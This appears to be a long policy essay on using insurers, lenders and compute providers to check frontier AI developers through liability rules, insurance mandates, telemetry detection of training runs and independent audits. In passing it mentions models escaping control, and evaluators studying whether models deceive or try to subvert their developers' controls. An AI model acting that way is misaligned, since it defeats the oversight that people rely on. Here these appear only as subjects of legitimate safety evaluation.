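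Insurers file these forms with state regulators so that they can use them, and one insurer may file in many states, so neither number shows how many policies exclude AI. AIG told reporters that it adopts the standard forms automatically. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that the lawyer Alana McMullin has seen more insurers filing the forms, but Bloomberg Law still describes their use as limited. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk falls under policies that neither mention nor exclude it. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that if they impose AI exclusions, it will advise clients to go elsewhere.

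These exclusions matter more to businesses that use AI than to frontier developers, whose ordinary policies would cover little of a catastrophe anyway. But the exclusions show how quickly insurers could exclude AI catastrophes if a compulsory scheme allowed it.

Specialist insurers such as Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which employs Trout, are trying to fill the gap. Both have links to the Lloyd's of London insurance market. But Bloomberg Law warns that some specialist policies cover only a named model used for a stated purpose, while others exclude systems that the policyholder cannot explain. A frontier developer releases new models often and cannot fully explain any of them, so either term might leave most of its business uninsured.

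### Two ways to make insurance compulsory

Trout compares two possible mandates, and thinks the first would achieve almost nothing.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that deploy AI | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | Many, including small and frequent ones | Specific catastrophes |
| Required limit | About $100m | $2bn or more |
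| Exclusions | Widely allowed | Not allowed for the specified catastrophes |
| Who may insure | Almost any insurer, including a pure captive | Only highly rated insurers, and no pure captives |

Under the broad mandate, insurers that specialise in unusual risks would probably compete for the business. They might charge too little to win customers and collect data, and would examine each developer only briefly. They would also exclude catastrophes if they could. Victims of everyday errors might find it easier to collect damages, but developers would have little new reason to prevent the worst accidents.

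The largest developers could avoid outside insurers by using a captive insurer, an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. If Google paid a premium to its own captive, the money would stay within the group, and so would any loss. The captive's managers would also work for the company they were supposed to check. Trout would therefore bar pure captives, which cover only their parent, from satisfying the mandate. A statute would also have to stop a developer from buying a policy from an independent insurer that passed the risk back to the developer's captive through reinsurance.

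Cover under the narrow mandate would be expensive and might be unavailable. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a policy of up to a few hundred million dollars would cost 6% to 10% of its limit each year. Technology companies typically pay 0.3% to 3% of the limit for insurance against professional errors. He expects insurers to refuse to cover much more than $500m. If a legislature required $2bn of cover without arranging for anyone to provide it, it would in effect ban frontier development.

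Trout prefers a mutual insurer owned by the developers. It would return surplus premiums to its members, could borrow their engineers, and would have a reason to fund safety research that helped them all. If developers failed to form one, the government could compel insurers to create a joint underwriting association, a pool in which insurers share a risk that none wants to take on alone. Trout expects the pool to charge more and do less to prevent accidents. Either body would probably have a monopoly, so it would not lose customers to rivals that copied its research.

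A mutual insurer would revive some of the difficulties of making rivals pay for each other's accidents, and its members might agree on lenient conditions. Requiring the mutual to have a high credit rating would put some pressure on it to charge enough, but would not make it demand the right precautions. Independent inspectors and directors from outside the industry would help more.

Even the narrow mandate's limit is small compared with the harm. In the earlier example, a $2bn precaution halves the 1% chance of a $1,000bn accident. With a $2bn policy, the insurer would expect to save only $10m from the precaution. The insurer and the developer together would expect to save $0.51bn, which is less than the $2bn cost, so they would not pay for it. The insurer would need about $300bn at stake before the precaution was worth buying.

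The insurer might also be willing to cover a reckless developer. An 8% premium on a $2bn policy would bring in $160m a year. If the developer had a 5% chance of causing the accident each year, the insurer would expect to pay out $100m a year and still profit, while society would expect to lose $50bn. Trout argues that insurers facing possible ruin take more care than this arithmetic implies, partly because regulators intervene when their capital runs low. But the insurer might take only enough care to protect its own $2bn, without accounting for the other $998bn in losses.

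A narrow mandate would therefore do more to improve inspection than to correct the developer's financial incentives. A $160m premium could pay for a large technical staff at the insurer, who might find cheap precautions that the developer had overlooked or risks that its founders had underestimated. The insurer would have much less reason to insist on a precaution that cost billions.

### Pricing, lobbying and regulation

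The most obvious objection is that insurers cannot price the risk. Schwarcz and Wolff, citing the record of cyber insurance, doubt that insurers can tell safer AI developers from more dangerous ones. Trout accepts that this will be hard but says a government agency would have the same difficulty, because most of the experts work for developers. He adds that insurers can impose conditions without pricing them, and can base premiums on rough measures such as the scale of a company's operations. Such premiums, like Friedman's formula for dividing liability among rivals, would depend on a developer's size rather than its care. They would discourage excessive activity even if they did little to make developers more careful.

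Trout also reviews how insurers have priced other catastrophes. Life insurers, which plan for epidemics, coped fairly well with COVID-19. Business-interruption insurers had not properly considered a pandemic and suffered large losses. The attacks of September 11th 2001 likewise surprised insurers that had not treated terrorism as a separate risk. Trout concludes that insurers can often handle a danger once they have identified it, even if their estimates are poor. A mandate that listed particular AI catastrophes would encourage insurers to study those, but could leave unlisted ones uncovered. He therefore suggests also requiring insurers to search for new threats.

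Insurers might lobby against stronger liability laws, since their own money would be at risk. Trout offers some reassurance, noting that lawyers for victims lobby on the other side, that courts tend to award more when a defendant is insured, and that a study of American tort reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found little sign that insurers had much influence. But this evidence is about ordinary insurers, so it is not very reassuring about a mutual for AI, which would represent the developers as well as their insurer.

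Another worry is that governments will rely on insurers instead of building their own expertise. Trout replies that private standards can lead to public ones, as with airbags, and that private regulation often works better when companies fear government intervention. He acknowledges that the subject needs a separate paper. A legislature could reduce the danger by giving a regulator access to the insurer's inspection reports, though developers might then be less open with inspectors.

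Trout's employer sells AI insurance and could gain from a law making it compulsory, although a monopoly mutual might take business from the company. He says the company did not fund the research, which had support from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative. Some of his evidence on prices and insurers' behaviour comes from private conversations in the industry, so it is hard to check.

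### The nuclear precedent

The narrow mandate has a precedent in American nuclear power. In the industry's early days, no insurer would cover a power plant. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which now runs until the end of 2065. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar system for "critical AI occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable, and its liability would be strict and capped by law.

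Under Price-Anderson, the operator of a large nuclear plant must carry $500m of liability insurance for each site, up from $450m before January 2024. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large reactors must contribute to a second layer, whichever plant caused it. The maximum contribution, last adjusted for inflation in 2023, is about $158m per reactor, with no more than about $25m due in any year. With roughly 95 reactors, the second layer comes to about $15bn. Together the two layers provide about $15.5bn, or a little over $16bn with a surcharge the law allows for claims and legal costs.

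Suppose an accident costs $10bn. The plant's insurer pays the first $500m, and reactor owners pay the other $9.5bn, at $100m per reactor, over at least four years. If the accident costs $50bn, the owners' liability stops at the cap, and Congress has to decide how to compensate the remaining victims. The second layer resembles Friedman's proposal for AI developers, except that it caps each company's contribution and does not vary it with the company's riskiness.

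The law concentrates liability on the operator indirectly. Victims can sue a reactor's designer, but the operator's insurance pays them because it covers anyone who is liable for the accident. Many other countries make the operator the only party that victims can sue. Both methods spare suppliers from buying separate cover for the same accident, which leaves insurers with more capacity to cover the operator. Trout adds that exclusive liability could protect insurers from lawsuits over their own inspections.

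Strict liability under the Act applies only if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", in which case operators give up many of their legal defences. The Commission declined to declare one after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. If a law for AI set the threshold for a critical occurrence too high, or left too much to an agency's judgement, victims of a serious accident might likewise still have to prove negligence.

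American Nuclear Insurers, a joint venture of private insurers, provides the first layer. Its engineers examine plant operations, radiation protection, releases into the environment and the records a plant would need to defend against a claim, and they share their recommendations with the operator. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual, covers the plants' own losses and is more concerned with fire and damage to machinery. It requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. In one case that Trout describes, after a utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute shared them with the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

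This suggests that inspectors connected to insurers can have influence, but it does not show how much safety insurers added. American nuclear plants also need a government licence, and federal inspectors work at each site. An AI insurer in a country that does not license AI developers would have to do more by itself. Most utilities did not compete for the same customers, so they had less reason than AI developers to hide problems from each other.

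Inspecting an AI model also differs from inspecting a reactor, which stays in one place and changes slowly. A developer can alter a model in days, and thieves can copy it. Much of the danger comes from people who misuse models, and Trout acknowledges that insurers find it harder to reduce losses from deliberate misuse or crime. There are also far fewer frontier developers than reactors. Five developers would each have to contribute $3bn to match the nuclear industry's second layer, and the total would cover only 1.5% of a $1,000bn accident.

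A cap could make the richest developers less careful. In 2024, Trout wrote that a cap should be well above what the liable company could pay, and suggested that one much higher than about $200bn would reduce activity without increasing care. If a developer worth as much as Anthropic is now would lose the full $1,000bn in the accident in the earlier example, halving the 1% risk would be worth $5bn to it, so it would pay $2bn for the precaution. With liability capped at $200bn, the precaution would be worth only $1bn to the developer, and it would skip it.

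Exclusive liability also conflicts with making lenders and compute providers check developers, because it would relieve those lenders and providers of liability. A legislature could accept this and rely on the insurer as the main outside checker. Or it could make lenders and compute providers liable only for damages above what the developer and its insurance could pay. That would preserve their incentive to check developers, but would lose some of the savings in litigation and insurance that exclusive liability offers.

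### A government backstop

According to the Hindustan Times report, unnamed industry officials have called for the American government to cover part of AI developers' liability. Terrorism insurance, which became hard to afford after the attacks of 2001, provides a precedent. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, as Congress renewed it in 2019, insurers must offer terrorism cover, and the government pays 80% of an insurer's losses above a deductible, with a $100bn annual cap on the programme. The government charges insurers nothing in advance, but it can recover some of the money later through a surcharge on policyholders.

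A free backstop for AI would make cover easier to buy but would give developers no reason to be careful. Charging every developer a flat fee would not help much. Trout points to the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which gets most of its money from a tax on each barrel of oil, whatever precautions the company takes. He expects such funds to create the worst moral hazard of any form of insurance, and thinks they are reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

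A fee based on risk could give developers the incentive that private insurers are too small to provide. Suppose the government covered $300bn of damages beyond the developer's $100bn of assets. If the developer had a 1% chance of a $1,000bn accident each year, a fair fee would be $3bn. The precaution that halved the risk would cut the fee by $1.5bn and the developer's own expected loss by $0.5bn. Together, these savings would just cover the precaution's $2bn cost.

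To set that fee, officials would have to estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened and verify that the developer had taken the precaution. Trout suggests that prediction markets might help with the estimate, but says they need considerable work. Officials who could make the estimate and verify the precaution could also order the developer to take it. The fee would still be useful for the remaining risk, because a developer would have to pay $1.5bn a year to operate the model even after taking every precaution regulators could identify.

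## Making compute providers liable

A compute provider already has information about developers that a bank or insurer would have to ask for. To bill customers, it measures how many chips each one uses and for how long. These measurements can suggest that a developer is training a very large model, but they don't show whether the model is dangerous or what the developer has done to make it safe. The provider would have to get that information from the developer or an outside evaluator, and its incentive to do so depends largely on what makes it liable.

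### What a compute provider can see

Heim, Fist and colleagues made the first full case for using compute providers to oversee developers in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They used providers' privacy policies and interviews with six providers to work out what providers know about their customers.

| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | Legal name, bank details, internet addresses | Yes, though customers can falsify some of it |
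| Chip use | Type and number of chips, hours rented | Yes, and it is very hard to falsify |
| Activity across the cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes |
| Activity of each chip | How busy it is, how fast it reads memory | Some providers do |
| Contents of the work | Code, training data and methods, safety tests | No |

The billing records alone give a rough measure of how much computation a developer uses. Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at 40% of capacity. After 29 days it has used 10^26 operations, the point at which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report a training run. But this total is only an upper limit on the computation used to train any one model. The developer may have trained ten smaller models, or used the chips to run an existing model for its customers.

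To tell large training runs from other work, a provider can look at how the chips behave. These runs keep thousands of chips steadily busy and exchanging data with each other, with little traffic to the internet. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested a classifier on about 1,400 jobs, using readings such as power, temperature and memory use that reveal nothing about a customer's code or data. The classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, and wrongly flagged about 3% of the jobs that were not training. That error rate is tolerable if the provider only questions the customers it flags, but not if it suspends them. The tests used at most eight data-centre chips at a time, so they are weak evidence of how well the classifier would work on a cluster of 100,000.

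Power use alone is less reliable. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that some non-training loads produced the same power pattern as training, and concluded that a detection shows only that a load follows a training-like schedule. A developer can also spread its work over several providers, each of which sees only its own part. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of monitoring methods, says this makes it harder to classify work and to enforce limits on customers. Anthropic buys computing power from Amazon, Google and SpaceXAI, so none of the three could calculate Anthropic's total from its own records. A regulator could do so if all three reported to it.

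### Three triggers for liability

A statute could make a provider liable for hosting a developer that causes harm, for continuing to host it after learning of a danger, or for failing to carry out a defined check. Each rule gives the provider a different reason to seek or avoid information.

A provider has the most reason to investigate if it is liable simply for hosting the developer. If a single provider had to pay the $900bn that the developer in the earlier example could not, the $2bn precaution that halves the 1% risk would cut the provider's expected liability by $4.5bn. The provider would want to know whether the developer had taken the precaution, and finding out could not increase its liability, because it would owe the money either way.

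Without the precaution, though, this liability would cost the provider an expected $9bn. If the developer paid $30bn in rent over the same period, the provider would have to charge 30% more to cover that cost. A small provider with $20bn of assets would expect to lose only $0.2bn, because it could never pay more than it owned, so it could undercut the large one. Developers would then move to the providers with the fewest assets. A statute could prevent this by requiring anyone who hosts a frontier developer to hold a minimum amount of assets or insurance.

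Dividing the liability would also weaken the incentive. If three providers each owed a third of the shortfall, the precaution would be worth only $1.5bn to each. They would have to act together to get the developer to take it, just as Friedman's rival developers would have to.

Holding a provider liable only if it continues to supply compute after learning of a danger is closer to the present law on aiding and abetting, and it rewards ignorance. Suppose the provider makes $3bn on the contract. It keeps the $3bn and owes nothing if it never learns that the developer skipped the precaution, but once it learns, it must give up the contract or accept an expected liability of $9bn. Since finding out can only cost it money, the provider would have reason to turn down even a free safety audit.

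Legislatures can discourage providers from staying ignorant by defining knowledge to include being aware that a fact is highly probable or deliberately ignoring the obvious. They can also let a regulator or an approved evaluator send a provider a formal warning, after which the provider can't claim ignorance. These measures make it harder for a provider to ignore evidence it receives, but give it little reason to look for more.

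The third option is to make the provider liable only if it fails to carry out a check defined in the statute. The provider will then want to know exactly what the statute lists. If the check costs $5m, even liability capped at $1bn would make it worthwhile, since a 1% chance of owing $1bn has an expected cost of $10m. A smaller company could pay $1bn, and the liability would add little to rents.

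The drawback is that the provider has no reason to look beyond the required check, and may prefer not to if victims could use what it found to accuse it of negligence. The statute would have to specify whether the provider is protected from other claims when a developer passes, and what the provider must do when a developer fails. Without the second rule, the provider could record the failure and keep renting chips to that developer.

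A defined duty suits compute providers best for now. They can reliably establish who is using their chips and how much, and can ask for evidence that an independent evaluator has examined the model, but they are not well placed to judge the model's safeguards themselves. Making them liable simply for hosting a model might encourage them to develop that ability, but until they did, it would mostly raise prices.

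### Rules on identifying customers

Governments have come closest to a duty of this kind in rules that require cloud companies to identify their customers, as banks must. In the last days of his first term, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose such a rule for foreign customers. President Biden's 2023 order added a requirement to report large training runs. The department published the resulting proposal in January 2024 (Justia, 2024).

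A rule proposed by the US Commerce Department would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and their ultimate owners. The companies would also have had to report any deal with a foreign customer that they knew could lead to the training of a large model useful for cyberattacks. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability of such training, and that the government could infer this awareness from wilful blindness.

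President Trump repealed the Biden order on January 20th 2025. In March 2026 Curl and Rozenshtein described customer-identification rules as "in flux". *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists the 2024 proposal as not finalised. The proposal covered only foreign customers, so it would have done little about American developers. Heim and colleagues argued for extending identification to domestic developers, whose models can be just as dangerous.

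SB 1047, a California bill, would have required the operator of a large computing cluster to record a customer's identity, payment details and business purpose before the customer used enough computing power to train a model that the bill covered. The operator would also have had to assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut down the customer's work promptly. The bill didn't require the operator to ask about safety tests. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and SB 53, which he signed a year later, left out the duties on cluster operators.

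Commerce's export-control bureau did issue a binding rule in November 2026, but the rule's stated aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip exports (BIS, 2026). A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The rule took effect on November 19th, but the department is taking comments until January 18th 2027 and could still change it.

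The rule is a useful model because it directly addresses suppliers' incentive to remain ignorant. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers come from the restricted countries. If the data centre won't provide the information, the government will presume that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

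The rule also makes it harder to split up the work because, as Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) notes, it adds together the computing power of linked data centres. A safety statute could copy both features. But it is much easier to find out where a company has its headquarters than whether its model is safe, so the presumption would work best for a simple fact, such as whether the developer has a safety report.

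### Confidentiality

Developers worry that closer monitoring would expose their secrets. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that detailed tracking could reveal training techniques, and the danger is greater when the provider also develops models. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) doubts that monitoring the content of customers' work on the necessary scale would be legally or commercially viable. It also cites a think tank's view that identifying customers conflicts with privacy rules.

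These are good reasons not to make providers read customers' code, but they are weaker objections to a duty based on billing records, which providers already keep. Heim and colleagues add that privacy laws mainly protect individuals, while a rule for frontier developers would cover a handful of large companies. As with checks between rival developers, an independent evaluator could report only a pass or a fail.

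Providers may eventually be able to confirm more for themselves. Some chips have a sealed area in which a customer can run a program and prove a fact about it without revealing the code or data. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that developers could use this technique, known as confidential computing, to prove facts about their work to a provider or regulator, such as that they ran a particular safety test and got a particular result. Heim and colleagues cautioned that nobody had yet fully validated these methods in commercial use. Even if the methods work, proof that a developer ran a test doesn't show that the test was good.

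### Wrongful cut-offs

If each chip rents for $3 an hour, mistakenly pausing the 100,000-chip run for a week would cost the provider about $50m in rent. The developer would also lose a week in a competitive market. Cutting off a model already in use could do more harm, because hospitals or businesses might depend on it. Curl and Rozenshtein also fear that officials could use power over access to computing to punish companies that the governing party dislikes.

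If a provider could owe billions for continuing service but nothing for suspending it by mistake, it would cut customers off too readily. The statute could limit the grounds for suspension, protect a provider that suspends service on those grounds in good faith, and make a provider that suspends service without such grounds compensate the customer. A developer should be able to appeal quickly to someone other than the provider or the official who asked for the suspension.

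The provider also has milder options. Heim and colleagues suggest slowing a customer's access or limiting certain work until the developer gets approval. Training is the best time to intervene because a developer can save a partly trained model and resume later, so a pause delays the developer but doesn't disrupt the public.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and the original provider can't withdraw it. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes from several studies of such models that oversight through cloud companies is necessary but insufficient. For these models, a provider has to do its checks before publication.

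### The telephone-company comparison

Dean Ball, who has advised the White House on AI policy, compares AI developers to telephone and electricity companies. *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a post about his proposals, quotes him as saying that victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. An electricity company may have to pay if its badly maintained lines start a fire, but not if a customer misuses the electricity. Ball was arguing against holding developers liable for their customers' misuse, but the comparison fits compute providers even better because they are one step further from the harm.

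There is a strong argument against making cloud companies liable merely for hosting AI developers. A cloud company knows how much computing power a developer uses, but it can't tell from this whether the developer is careful, just as an electricity company can't tell whether a factory is careful from how much power it uses. But utilities usually have to serve everyone in their area, while cloud companies choose their customers and negotiate large contracts with frontier developers one by one, so they can easily ask for a safety report.

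American regulators also require telephone companies to take steps to stop new customers from using their networks for illegal calls. In 2024 Lingo Telecom agreed to pay a $1m penalty after it carried robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice. The money went to the government, not to the people who received the calls, which suggests that a duty to check need not make the provider liable for all the harm.

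Ball also opposes any limit on computing power within America. Requiring a safety report to be filed before a very large training run would not ration chips, though it could become a limit if officials were slow to accept reports. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he argues more broadly that liability gives companies only a weak reason to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to ignore such extreme costs. If so, a provider's managers might respond more to a penalty for skipping the check, payable whether or not an accident follows, than to a small chance of owing $900bn.

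### Developers that own their data centres

A rule for compute providers adds no outside check if the developer is its own provider. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI train their models in their own data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic rely heavily on other companies for compute, so the rule would have the most influence on them.

Heim and colleagues would hold a company to its duties even if it describes its computing power as internal. They point out that a provider and a developer with the same owner have an unusually strong incentive to collude on false reports. They suggest more outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers, and rules to keep the two businesses independent. A statute could also require a developer that supplies its own computing power to hire an outside evaluator who reports directly to the regulator.

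Liability can still be useful within a corporate group. Google's DeepMind is a subsidiary, so limited liability might protect its parent if DeepMind could not pay for an accident. If the law treated the parent as DeepMind's host and made hosts pay any damages that developers left unpaid, victims could reach the parent's assets without piercing the corporate veil. Akey and Appel's findings suggest that the parent would respond to this liability.

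The rule could also encourage developers to buy their own chips. A 30% rise in rent would give Anthropic a good reason to do so, but a $5m safety check would not. If a statute defined the provider as the owner of the chips, liability might fall only on an indebted leasing company like those that supply Anthropic. The definition should also cover whoever operates the data centre and can switch the chips off.

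### A missing safety report

Suppose the law requires developers to file a safety report with a regulator before a training run passes 10^26 operations, and to send their compute provider a receipt. On day 29, the provider's records show that the developer with 100,000 chips has used more than 10^26 operations. The activity looks like training, but the provider has not received a receipt. The developer may have trained several smaller models, forgotten to send the receipt, or never written a report.

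| Trigger | Provider's duty | Exposure if the model later causes the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting as such | None | $900bn, whether or not it asks for the report |
| Continuing after knowledge of danger | To stop once it knows of the danger | Probably nothing before then, and up to $900bn afterwards |
| Failing a defined duty to check | To ask, tell the regulator and pause the run by a deadline | Nothing if it does so, and up to $900bn or a lower cap if it doesn't |

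If the provider is liable simply for hosting, it has good reason to ask for the report and to pause the run if the developer refuses. The $2bn precaution would save the provider $4.5bn, while a week's pause would cost it $50m in rent. Pausing is therefore worthwhile if it has more than about a 1% chance of persuading the developer to take the precaution.

If liability depends on knowing that a model is dangerous, a compute provider's lawyers may advise it not to ask the developer about a missing report. Until it asks, the provider knows only that the report is missing, and the reply might reveal that the developer's own tests had found a serious problem. The legislature could presume that a provider knows a report is missing if it hasn't seen a receipt within 14 days, but that presumption would not show that the model was dangerous. To make a missing report enough for liability, the statute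 would have to forbid the provider to continue supplying compute without one, which amounts to a duty to check.

Under that duty, the provider should act before day 29. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal for warnings at set fractions of a threshold. A warning at the halfway point would come after about two weeks and give the developer another two weeks to produce the report. If the report hadn't arrived by then, the provider would tell the regulator and pause the run when it reached the threshold.

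A provider that ignored the duty might still avoid paying after an accident by arguing that its failure to ask for a report caused no harm, because the developer would have filed an acceptable one and trained the same model anyway. Victims would find this hard to disprove. The statute could put the burden of proof on the provider instead, or impose a fixed penalty that doesn't depend on causation.

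Pausing the run also achieves little if the developer can copy the partly trained model to another provider. The new provider would see only the rest of the run, which might not reach 10^26 operations by itself. The regulator would have to tell other providers about the missing report, and the statute would have to bar them from continuing the run until the developer filed it.

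## What a check of a developer's safety practices involves

A receipt for a safety report shows a compute provider only that the report exists. Before relying on the report, the provider, like a liable lender or insurer, has to find out what the developer does. In late 2026, all three can easily confirm that a developer has a safety policy. With much more effort, they can gather some evidence that its staff follow it, but nobody can yet prove that a frontier model is safe.

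### Policies, compliance and safety

Suppose a developer promises to test every new model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and to hold back any model that scores above a set limit. The published promise proves that the policy exists. Dated results for each model, and records of a launch that managers postponed because the model scored above the limit, would be evidence that staff follow it. A model that passed might still break into a company's network, because the tests covered only some of what it can do.

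Developers will tend to offer whatever evidence is easiest to produce. Insurers now ask AI companies for test results and details of human oversight, according to *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*, a Help Net Security interview with the insurance lawyer David Halbreich. Halbreich says a risk manager can more easily vouch for a company's policies than for how staff follow them. He advises companies to negotiate narrower statements when an insurer asks for too much. An insurer that accepts a narrower statement may learn only that the policies exist.

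### Harms and documents

The check starts with a list of the harms that the lender, insurer or compute provider might have to pay for. The list could begin with catastrophic risks, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

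That definition might not cover a worm that a criminal wrote with a model's help and then released on his own. A compute provider liable for such an attack would have to add this kind of harm to the list. For each harm, the developer should be able to name the models that could cause it, the tests that measure the danger and the safeguards against it, rather than give only a general assurance that it takes misuse seriously.

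The next step is to read the developer's own documents and compare them. These include its safety framework, which describes how it finds and limits catastrophic risks; the system card for each model, which reports the model's tests; and any incident reports. If the developer promised a test in its framework, the system card should give the score, the limit and how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, because a statement that the risk is acceptable is weak evidence on its own.

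From January 2028, the Illinois act will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500m to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must cover subjects including danger thresholds, the security of unreleased models and the use of models inside the company. But each developer chooses its own thresholds, so it could set lax ones and still comply fully.

The act also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but exempts those reports from freedom-of-information requests. A lender would therefore need a term in the loan agreement that entitles it to copies.

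Even a detailed report may not justify its conclusion. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI systems automating AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, which METR considered little evidence of the overall risk because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

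METR had more information than an ordinary lender would. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A lender that read only the report could easily have accepted an argument that specialists rejected, though METR's finding does not mean that the risk was high.

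### Audits and certificates

Independent audits should make compliance easier to check, but lenders, insurers and compute providers can't yet rely on the audits that Illinois will require. Illinois's law requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from January 1st 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify as large if that is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires an independent audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work as intended.

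The auditor will have access to all the material it reasonably needs, including documents that the developer published only in part. The developer may forbid copying and require the auditor to work on its premises. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material departures, and assess its internal controls in detail. The report is good evidence of whether staff follow the policy, but much weaker evidence of whether the model is safe, because the auditor checks compliance with the act and the developer's own framework.

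Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Even the state attorney general may receive only a redacted version. Lenders, insurers and compute providers should therefore secure a contractual right to read the full report, on the developer's premises if necessary. They could not sue under the act to obtain the report, because only the attorney general can enforce the act, according to Wilson Sonsini. A developer that offers the summary but refuses to show the list of departures has not responded adequately.

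California has begun to set rules for AI auditors. Governor Newsom signed two bills on this in September 2026, CIO Dive reports. SB 813 establishes how independent organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The state has until January 1st 2029 to set up the registry, according to CalMatters. In MLex (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum calls the laws a first step towards audit requirements. Being on the registry will not by itself show that an auditor can test a frontier model.

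A lender can already ask for a certificate under AIUC-1, a private standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that companies whose systems pass the audit could get better insurance terms. The standard mainly covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Zeltser treats a certificate as useful evidence that an auditor has tested an agent's controls, but recommends checking which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered. A certificate for a developer's customer-service agent would give a lender almost no information about the frontier model the developer is training next.

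### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators who work inside a developer can learn more than auditors who check it once a year. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give a team of outsiders ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would verify that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess its models and training. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

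Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR can publicly object to the removals.

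Other evaluators at Anthropic have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report, needs approval to publish. A lender should therefore ask which terms an evaluator worked under before treating a favourable report as independent.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16th, named four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will analyse the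 internal workings of models during training.

The newsletter writer thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is a serious gap for a lender, because compliance is what it most needs an insider to verify. OpenAI replied to critics that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

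Interviews with employees can fill some of the gaps that documents leave. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says of employees, "They tell you what you're missing." She objects that OpenAI's assessors cannot read Slack, where staff talk to each other, and that few are allowed to interview employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone OpenAI has not approved in advance. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

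Employees may also be afraid to talk to outside assessors. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, the dismissals give other employees reason to be careful about what they tell outsiders.

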